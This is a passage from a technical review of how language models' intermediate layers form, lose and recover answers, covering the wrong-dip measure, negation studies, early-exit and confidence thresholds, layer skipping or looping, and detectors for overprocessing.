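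In the film-review task, Pythia-6.9B favours "positive" on average until the last layer. This may only be the model's default, not an answer worked out from the review, even though the last layer would appear to correct a wrong answer for a negative review and keep a right one for a positive review. Chen and colleagues avoid the same problem by subtracting the model's digit preferences on the stripped prompt.

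### The wrong-dip

Another way to remove a fixed default is to compare two prompts that differ only in the word that decides the answer. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, built 278 such pairs, of which 200 reverse a value, 48 use explicit negation and 30 concern permission. Both prompts in a pair have the same two candidate answers. For each prompt and layer, Deng takes the first candidate's logit minus the second's, called the margin, and then subtracts one prompt's margin from the other's:

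$$\mathrm{DiD}^{\ell} = m_a^{\ell} - m_b^{\ell}$$

DiD stands for difference-in-differences. In this invented example, prompt $a$ is "The guard did shut the gate, so the gate is", and prompt $b$ replaces "did shut" with "did not shut". The margin is the logit of "closed" minus the logit of "open", and the model has 28 layers.

| Layer | Margin with "did shut" | Margin with "did not shut" | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
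| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 14 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| 27 | 3.0 | −1.0 | +4.0 |

At layer 6, "closed" leads in both prompts. The DiD is zero, which shows that "not" has had no effect yet, although "closed" would look like a wrong answer from the second prompt alone. At layer 14, "not" makes "closed" more likely, which is the wrong direction. Deng calls this the wrong-dip and measures it as the furthest the DiD goes in the direction opposite to its final sign, between 25 and 90 per cent of the model's depth. The later return to the right sign is called late rescue.

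The lowest DiD across many layers also reflects noise, because a DiD that only fluctuates around zero will usually be negative at some layer. Comparisons between models or between items are therefore more informative than the size of any one minimum.

Deng checked whether the lens had created the dip. The dip shrank under a tuned lens trained on the same kind of prompt as the test but returned under one trained on general text, which suggests that the first lens had learned to remove it. Deng also transferred middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, and the wrong candidate gained there too. Deng calls the dip measured this way the causal dip. This check mattered most for Llama-3-8B, whose dip was 0.72 with the logit lens but only 0.023 after the transfer.

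### Model families and training

Deng compared instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. A positive change means that the tuned version has the deeper causal dip.

| Model | Change in causal dip | Paired t |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
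| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +0.058 | 3.10 |

The increase from 3 billion parameters upwards is clear in Qwen2.5, but that is the only family with more than one size. Deng describes Llama's change as a significant reversal, although a t value of −2.31 is weak evidence when it is one of nine tests. (Deng counts 17 models in all, while nine pairs would make 18.)

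Deng attributes the differences to the companies' recipes for instruction tuning, but a further experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Deng fine-tuned three base models in two ways. Output-only training rewarded correct final answers. The other method also penalised the model whenever a margin between 30 and 85 per cent of its depth favoured the wrong answer. The table shows the causal dips.

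| Base model | Before training | Output-only training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

In the two Qwen models, the penalty cut the dip by 67 and 70 per cent from its starting value, while output-only training deepened it to 2.8 and 1.6 times that value. Accuracy on held-out items was nearly the same with both methods. In the smaller model it was 100 per cent for each, and in the larger one it was 99.6 per cent with the penalty and 100 per cent without it. The penalty acts on logit-lens margins, but the table uses the transfer test, so the improvement isn't just a result of training on the measure used for evaluation.

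Output-only training deepened the dip in Qwen but reduced it in Llama, so the starting model matters as well as the training recipe. The models trained with the penalty do just as well without most of the dip, so a deep dip isn't necessary to reach the right answer.

### Damage to the layers that rescue

If late layers correct some answers, weakening those layers should affect those answers most. Deng removed the contributions of the last 15 per cent of layers in Qwen2.5-7B. On the original pairs, accuracy fell only from 98 to 95 per cent. In the third of items with the deepest dips, 11.0 per cent of answers changed, compared with none in the third with the shallowest. On 200 further pairs, which ask who did what to whom, 29.3 per cent of answers changed in the deepest third and 3.4 per cent in the shallowest.

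This is good evidence that late layers correct some wrong answers, but it also limits how much of the model's accuracy can depend on those corrections. Without any contribution from the last 15 per cent of layers, 95 per cent of the original answers are still right, so for most items the right answer is in place before those layers.

The same idea applies to compression, which makes a model smaller or cheaper to run. Deng replaced weight matrices in late layers with simpler approximations. In small Qwen models, items with deep dips were three to seven times as likely to change. Removing late layers had a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B, where the items that changed had an average dip of 1.22, compared with 0.43 for the rest.

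By contrast, the dip predicted almost none of the failures caused by quantization, which stores weights at lower precision throughout the network. A small final margin predicted some of them. This counts against the idea that a deep dip is just another sign of a hard item. Comparing items with equal final margins would test the idea more directly.

The link to late layers is less clear in other results. Items with deep dips were also more likely to fail when Deng pruned the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The penalty's benefit for compression appeared in the middle layers too. After these were approximated, Qwen2.5-7B kept 94.3 per cent accuracy with the penalty and 87.2 per cent with output-only training, a significant difference in two of three training runs. After the late layers were approximated, both versions scored close to 100 per cent, so that test could not show whether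 the penalty reduced the need for late rescue.

Deng separates late rescue from readout failure, in which a model favours the right answer internally but doesn't output it in the required form. On 96 pairs of everyday scenarios, Llama-3-8B got 54 per cent right when it had to generate a choice between A and B. When Deng instead compared the probabilities of the full answer phrases, the model got 85 per cent right. Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 69 to 72 per cent, a difference of three pairs, so readout failure explains much less of its error.

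Measured damage also depends on whether answers are phrase-based or freely generated. When the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B were weakened, its phrase-based answers changed for 48 per cent of the items with the deepest dips and none of those with the shallowest. In a similar comparison, freely generated answers changed for 50 and 36 per cent of items, a difference that could be due to chance. On another set of scenarios, damage changed up to 100 per cent of generated answers but only 3 to 39 per cent of phrase-based ones. A model may therefore keep many of its underlying preferences after compression even if its written answers collapse.

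### Negation and the limits of DiD

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Process Negation* that some late layers worsen models' handling of negation. Their prompts include "An animal that cannot fly is a", which models often complete with "bird". In six open models, the right answer outscored the wrong one on 92 to 97 per cent of prompts without negation, but on only 45 to 58 per cent of prompts with it.

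Zhou and colleagues also found that negation moves the margin in the right direction in 95 to 98 per cent of pairs, regardless of which answer ends up ahead. This measure, which they call sensitivity, is based on the sign of the DiD at the last layer. Deng treats that sign as the model's output decision, but later layers can correct the sign without correcting the answer. If the final margins in the gate example were 3.0 and 0.5, the DiD would be +2.5, yet the model would answer "closed" both times.

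To find the cause of the errors, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention to the first and the current token in a chosen layer and every layer above it. This raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent in Mistral-7B. These figures are for the best layer in each model, so they probably overstate the gain a little. Accuracy on prompts without negation fell only slightly, because it had almost reached its normal level by that layer.

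Restricting attention in only a few layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time lowered accuracy around layer 14, raised it around layer 17 and had little effect in later layers. Attention therefore helped around layer 14 and hurt only about three layers later, so an overall assessment of "the late layers" would miss both effects.

Late correction can also determine whether a model obeys an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used the logit lens to track the probability of a forbidden word through 28 layers. The probability stays near zero up to about layer 21. It then peaks around layer 25 and falls when the model obeys, but keeps rising when the model fails.

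### A commitment or a default guess?

A wrong answer at a middle layer may be provisional if some of the question's information has not yet reached the position being read. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In Gemma 3-12B, the effect of "not" reaches the last position mostly through other words, around layers 22 to 25. A reading of "Madrid" before those layers may therefore be an answer to the question without the "not".

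The later correction can be too weak. One attention head helps to retrieve the original answer by attending to words such as "Spain". Under negation, the share of its attention on these words falls from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent when the model succeeds, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent when it fails. Current models still have this problem. Under negation, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the answer it had correctly given without negation in 52 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40 per cent.

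Yoon and colleagues found that when models must avoid a given answer, they tend to favour one alternative in each category, such as "Paris" for capitals. "Paris" is right when the answer to avoid is "Madrid", but models fail more often when the favourite is itself the answer to avoid. A change from "Madrid" to "Paris" may therefore replace one default with another, even though the final answer is right.

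*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that models are often overconfident in wrong answers at earlier layers, so confidence alone is not a reliable check on an intermediate answer. A better check is whether removing the answer from the state changes the output. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction of the answer token at four depths. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 per cent of cases on one test. The effect clearly peaked in the late layers, so at least in this case, the output depended most on the late states.

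Deng's wrong-dip is harder to explain as a default answer, because missing information would give a difference-in-differences (DiD) of zero and a fixed preference would cancel out. But the transfer test only shows which answer a state favours when the original text can't be read. In the real run, later attention heads can still read that text, so a wrong answer that leads at an intermediate layer may not last.

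A default that depends on the prompt wouldn't cancel out either. Take the pair "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", each followed by a question about which animal did the chasing. A layer that favours whichever animal came last would be wrong both times and produce a deep wrong-dip without computing who chased whom. This could help explain why Qwen2.5-7B's causal dip is 0.47 on the pairs about who did what to whom and only 0.16 on the original ones. Rewording the sentences so that the chaser comes last, as in "The cat fled from the dog", could test this. If the dip comes from word order, it should disappear.

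## Whether to run fewer layers or more

Late layers lose some right answers and correct some wrong ones, so the best place to stop differs from run to run. Chen and colleagues' categories suggest different responses to different failures. In an Overprocessed run, the model had a usable answer and lost it, so stopping earlier or skipping the harmful layers should help. In an Unresolved run, the answer never became usable, so the model may need more computation. In a Misresolved run, the late layers have settled on one digit, usually a wrong one. No earlier layer has a usable right answer, and extra layers probably won't change the digit.

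All four outcomes are common in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The figures are percentages of runs and exclude the 650 in which the probe was never right.

| Task family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Tracking | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Computing | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Conditional | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Function Call | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
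| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Loop-unrolled | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |
| All | 41.5 | 26.4 | 8.5 | 23.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no single early-exit policy can serve all these cases. Knowing the task isn't enough to choose a policy either, because the mix of cases also changes with difficulty. When function calls go from one level deep to three, the Unresolved share rises from 19.1 to 57.4 per cent. When arithmetic programs go from two steps to four, the Overprocessed share rises from 25.4 to 47.5 per cent.

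The evidence is weaker for the remedies than for the categories. None of the code study's interventions, including re-injection, gave an Unresolved run more layers. Larger models have fewer Unresolved runs, but they differ from small ones in more than depth. For Overprocessed runs, stopping exactly at FJC would often fail, since states from that layer produced the right digit in fewer than half of the transfers. A useful exit would have to come after the right digit ranks first in the model's own output step and before the wrong digit outranks it.

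### Stopping by confidence or by agreement

An early-exit rule reads a prediction after each layer and decides whether to accept it. One common rule looks at confidence, the probability of the leading answer. Another looks for agreement between successive layers, which is the idea behind *BERT Loses Patience* (2020), a method for text classifiers that stops once the prediction has stabilised. Both fit the same short algorithm:

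1. Choose a confidence threshold $\lambda$ or a patience $t$, and start at the first layer.
2. Run the layer and read off the leading answer and its probability.
3. Under the confidence rule, stop if the probability is at least $\lambda$. Under the agreement rule, stop if the last $t$ layers have all given this answer.
4. Otherwise go on to the next layer. After the last layer, output whatever leads.

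The invented readings from the first section show how much the answer depends on $\lambda$. The leading digits at layers 8, 18, 22 and 27 were 4, 5, 6 and 6, with probabilities of 0.41, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.88, and the right answer was 5. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the model stops at layer 8 and answers 4. With $\lambda = 0.7$, it stops at layer 18 and correctly answers 5, but with $\lambda = 0.8$ it continues to layer 27 and answers 6. The agreement rule with $t = 2$ also answers 6, because 5 leads at only one of the four layers.

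If the model has settled on a wrong answer, both rules only make it output that answer sooner. Both may let an unfinished computation run to the last layer, but an ordinary transformer has no more layers with which to continue it.

Kaya and colleagues pointed out that a confidence rule often misses destructive overthinking. The correct early predictions tend to have low confidence, so the image continues to the later layers that misclassify it. Their exits still cut computation by more than half on the two CIFAR datasets and by more than a quarter on Tiny ImageNet. On images with the white square that triggers the planted rule, the exits raised accuracy from 12 to 84 per cent, but this is an unusually easy case because the planted rule acts only late in the network.

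Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM; Schuster and colleagues, 2022) applied confidence-based exits to text generation. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* points out that earlier work of this kind chose its thresholds by comparing the early output with the final layer's output. That makes sense if the aim is to save time, but if the full model outputs 6 and the early exit returns the correct answer, 5, the 5 counts as a mistake. The tuning therefore favours thresholds that reproduce the full model's errors.

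Exiting early is also difficult when generating text, because each new token attends to earlier tokens at every layer, and a token that exited at layer 10 has no states above layer 10. The usual fix is to copy its last state to the layers above. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) tested this with exits at the earliest layer whose prediction matches the final one, which should be harmless. The quality score for dialogue summaries still fell by 0.67 points with T5-small and 1.24 with T5-large, and on the longer texts of the Multi-News dataset it fell by 7.99. Copied states can therefore make later predictions worse even when the token that exited was right.

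### A threshold that allows for bad context

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* sets the threshold with overthinking in mind. The model exits at the first layer whose confidence reaches $\lambda$. If no layer reaches it, the model discards the examples or documents in the prompt and answers the bare question. To choose $\lambda$, the researchers compare two losses on calibration questions with known answers:

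$$\ell_c = \ell(\mathrm{early\ exit,\ with\ context}) - \ell(\mathrm{full\ model,\ without\ context})$$

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the average of $\ell_c$ is the share of answers that the context changes from right to wrong minus the share that it changes from wrong to right. A statistical procedure then picks a threshold that should keep this average below a chosen tolerance on new questions of the same kind.

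An older version of the procedure replaced negative values of $\ell_c$ with zero, which ignored the rescued answers and made the rule very cautious. Keeping the negative values made the model more than 50 per cent faster than previous approaches on all nine tasks. But the guarantee then limits only the average harm, with rescued answers offsetting spoiled ones. If context rescues 20 answers in 100 and spoils 15, the average is −0.05 and the rule passes, although 15 users got a worse answer than they would have without context. The older version would have recorded an average of 0.15.

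The method suits prompts with false examples or misleading documents, because the question still makes sense without them. It has no obvious use for Chen and colleagues' programs, because the context is the program itself and the model can only guess without it.

### Less to skip in newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how many layers a model could skip if the similarity between each layer's output and the final layer's output were known in advance. The table shows the largest share of layers skipped on exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K) with accuracy falling by no more than about 5 points.

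| Model | Skipped on MMLU (%) | Skipped on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69 | 2.13 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| OSS-20B | 7.26 | 4.48 |

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so 0.10 per cent means about one skipped layer every 28 tokens. OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is the exception to the decline. Each dataset has only 100 questions, so 5 points is five questions, and small differences in the table mean little.

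These results are about wasted computation. The exit condition requires a layer to resemble the last one, so it rules out layers whose answer is better than the final answer. Under this test, a model could show almost no potential to save computation and still lose correct answers in its later layers.

### What an oracle knows

Wei and colleagues used an oracle with access to the final layer's output. A stronger oracle, like the one behind Kaya and colleagues' 75 per cent figure, has access to the true answer, so it benefits when a layer is right by chance. On a question with four options, a model that picks letters at random has a probability of $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94 per cent, of being right at least once in ten attempts.

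The effect appears in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025), which searches for a separate path through the layers for each question. A path may skip layers or run a block of them several times, without changing any weights. The number of possible paths is enormous, so the paper uses Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the normal order, tries edits such as "skip two layers" or "repeat the next three", and spends more of its attempts on edits that have worked well. Each question gets 200 attempts. A path receives a reward of 1 if it produces the correct answer, minus a penalty for length, so the search needs to have the correct answer to each question in advance.

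Li and colleagues report that the search found a path to the right answer for more than 60 per cent of the questions a model had originally got wrong. For more than 75 per cent of the questions it had got right, a shorter path also gave the right answer. The table shows the accuracy of three of the six models before and after the search. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions, and DART contains mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty.

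| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | DART-1 (easiest) | DART-5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-3B base | 27.8 → 95.8 | 20.8 → 98.2 | 7.0 → 63.6 | 1.4 → 25.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B instruct | 76.0 → 95.8 | 69.0 → 98.2 | 10.0 → 84.2 | 12.4 → 47.8 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B base | 24.8 → 95.8 | 21.4 → 97.4 | 12.6 → 57.6 | 1.8 → 16.8 |

All six models finish at exactly 95.8 per cent on ARC-Easy, although they start between 24.8 and 76.0. They also finish higher on the harder ARC set than on the easier one. If the search were uncovering what each model knows, the weaker models should finish lower. It seems much more likely that the search gets nearly every question right when it can try enough letters, and misses the last few because of something in their format or scoring.

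Luck probably explains fewer of the corrections on the mathematics problems, where the answer is free-form. The published accuracies imply that the search corrects an average of about 43 per cent of wrong answers there, compared with 83 to 98 per cent on ARC. Some of the corrections in mathematics may well reflect computations that the normal layer order spoils. The researchers also take the short correcting paths as a sign of severe overthinking, but a search that penalises length will find short paths whatever the cause of the error.

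### From the search to a usable rule

The follow-up, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), shows how much of the gain remains when the correct answers aren't available. It uses paths that the search had found to train a small network to read a question and predict a path in advance. The network divides the layers into segments of at most four and marks each one "skip", "keep" or "repeat once". The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. The two columns start from different baselines (37.7 and 51.1 per cent on the easiest grade), so only the gains are comparable.

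| Difficulty | Gain from search with the true answer | Gain from the predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 47.3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 43.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 42.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 31.7 | 0.8 |

On average the predictor achieves 2.3 points, about 6 per cent of the 39.9 that the search achieves. Li and colleagues also report 74.5 per cent on the easiest grade when the predictor may propose five paths, compared with 65.2 per cent for five ordinary samples. The 74.5 per cent figure counts a question as solved if any of the five answers is right, so it still depends on an oracle, though to a lesser degree.

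The small gain seems to transfer to other problem sets. With a different model, a predictor trained only on DART raised accuracy on two other sets of arithmetic word problems, from 59.1 to 63.8 per cent on one and from 41.7 to 46.7 per cent on the other. The reported time savings are harder to understand, because on the easiest problems the model ran an average of 23.3 of its 24 layers, 3 per cent fewer than normal, yet took 17 per cent less time.

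The most interesting use of the code study's categories would be to compare questions that only skipping layers corrects with questions that only repeating layers corrects. If the first group were mostly overwritten answers and the second mostly unfinished ones, that would be good independent evidence for skipping layers when an answer is overwritten and repeating them when it is unfinished. But with 200 attempts per question, some corrections would happen by chance, making the two groups harder to tell apart.

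### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers are built or adapted to run the same layers more than once before producing each token. This makes it practical to use more computation per token, but these models can also overthink. *Think-at-Hard* (Fu, You and colleagues, 2025) trained a looped model with 1.7 billion parameters, following the Ouro design, and compared its next-token predictions after one pass and after two.

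| | Right after two passes | Wrong after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Right after one pass | 71.0% | 2.1% |
| Wrong after one pass | 8.7% | 18.2% |

The second pass raises accuracy from 73.1 to 79.7 per cent. Correcting wrong answers adds 8.7 points, and changing right answers to wrong ones loses 2.1, which the researchers call latent overthinking. An oracle that runs the second pass only where the first was wrong avoids that loss and reaches 81.8 per cent. For this model, most of the benefit comes from running the extra pass, and choosing when to run it adds little more.

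Fu and colleagues then designed TaH, a model that makes a second pass only for some tokens. A small network, the decider, uses the hidden states from the first pass to select about 7 per cent of tokens for another. The results at 1.7 billion parameters are the percentages of competition mathematics problems (AMC23) and programming tasks (HumanEval++) solved.

| Model and rule | AMC23 | HumanEval++ |
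|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one pass | 39.7 | 39.0 |
| TaH with the learned decider | 40.9 | 50.0 |
| TaH with the oracle | 68.8 | 72.9 |

On AMC23, the oracle's advantage shrinks from 29 points to about one. The oracle also depends on a larger model. A newly written solution has no token-by-token answer key, so Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B's predictions to judge whether the smaller model's first choice was acceptable at each token.

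In a smaller version of the model, the decider matches the oracle's choices about 83 per cent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in the 1.7-billion-parameter tests the oracle assigned a second pass to only 12 to 19 per cent of tokens. A decider that never assigned one would have matched the oracle 81 to 88 per cent of the time.

TaH beats the standard model by an average of 3.8 points over nine benchmarks. When Fu and colleagues prevented it from making any second pass, it still led by 2.1 points. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from the way they trained the model, and the selective passes add the remaining 1.7 points. On a set of competition problems, TaH took 43 per cent longer than the standard model, although only 6 per cent of tokens received a second pass.

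Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, asked whether adding a loop to an already trained model is worth the extra computation. Repeating $m$ of $N$ layers multiplies the computation for every token by $(N+m)/N$, about 1.25 in most of their tests. They compared each looped model with a matching model trained on the same data without the loop. At 0.8 billion parameters, the loop raised average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks from 44.2 to 48.3 per cent. At 4 and 9 billion, it made no significant difference (82.7 against 82.3, and 86.5 against 85.9). The 4-billion model gained nothing on much harder questions either, so the benchmarks weren't simply too easy to show a gain.

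Even the small model's gain from looping should be compared with other ways of raising its score. Small models often run out of space before they finish an answer. A rule that cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer raised the unlooped model's score from 43.9 to 54.2 per cent, a larger gain than looping had produced. With the rule applied to both, the looped model still led by 2.3 points. Sukthanker and Cameron note that earlier studies of skipping and repeating layers didn't compare their results with such baselines.

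Their loops apply to every token, so an average change of zero could hide corrections and losses that cancel out, and a rule that loops only selected tokens could still help. But the result does count against the simplest reading of "Unresolved needs more depth", which is that repeating some layers will complete the unfinished answers. Jeddi, Ciccone and Taati's *LoopFormer* (2026) is a looped design with elastic depth, meaning the number of passes can vary. Chen and colleagues list it among the systems that can change how much computation a token receives but still need a signal for when more computation helps or begins to hurt.

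### Recognising the failure without the answer

FJC depends on the true answer, so a running system can't compute the four categories directly. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of them in the digit probabilities from context-stripped decoding. One such sign is entropy:

$$H(\ell) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is low when one digit has nearly all the probability and high when several share it. A sustained rise in entropy over the late layers was the best single sign of an Overprocessed run, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.86.

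AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks cases. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen Overprocessed run scores higher than a randomly chosen run of another kind. Suppose three Overprocessed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four other runs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The Overprocessed run scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

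Even a score that ranks runs well produces many errors when a system has to act on it. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.85, a threshold that catches 75 per cent of Overprocessed runs also flags about 21 per cent of the rest. In 1,000 runs with the study's proportions, that means 198 correct alarms, 66 missed cases and about 155 false alarms. Many of the false alarms would be for runs that were going to end correctly.

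Entropy can also miss a clean takeover. In the invented example it goes from 0.75 at layer 18 to 0.78 at layer 22, then drops to 0.39 at layer 27, because by then the model is confident in the wrong digit. (These values come from the logit lens, but the same could happen in context-stripped decoding.)

Chen and colleagues also built a summary score from the final state, which separates Resolved runs from all others with an AUC of 0.850. The score could help a user identify answers to distrust, but it doesn't indicate whether the model should have stopped earlier or continued.

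A detector combining entropy and confidence assigned the correct label, out of four, to 64.3 per cent of runs. Always answering "Resolved" would score 41.5 per cent, and always giving the most common label for the task family would score about 46. Part of the detector's remaining advantage comes from how the labels are defined. A run without an FJC is labelled Misresolved if, in context-stripped decoding, some digit's probability averages at least one half over the last quarter of the layers, and Unresolved otherwise. The detector uses the same probabilities, so it can separate these two labels without identifying the cause. The cutoff also gives runs at 0.49 and 0.51 different labels and different remedies, though they are practically the same.

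Even a correct label would not identify the layer at which to stop. A controller can't find FJC, so it would have to choose the layer by some other sign, and rising entropy in the last quarter of the network appears too late to prevent the damage in that pass. The system could run the model again with an earlier exit, but this would take more compute. Detection also takes a lot of compute, because context-stripped decoding needs a separate run for every layer it tests.

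A detector that also uses the probe needs labelled programs of the same family. Chen and colleagues found that removing either the probe or context-stripped decoding from a learned classifier lowered its balanced accuracy, the average over the four categories, from 0.62 to about 0.40. Users rarely have thousands of labelled programs similar to their own code, and the answers to that code are rarely one digit long.
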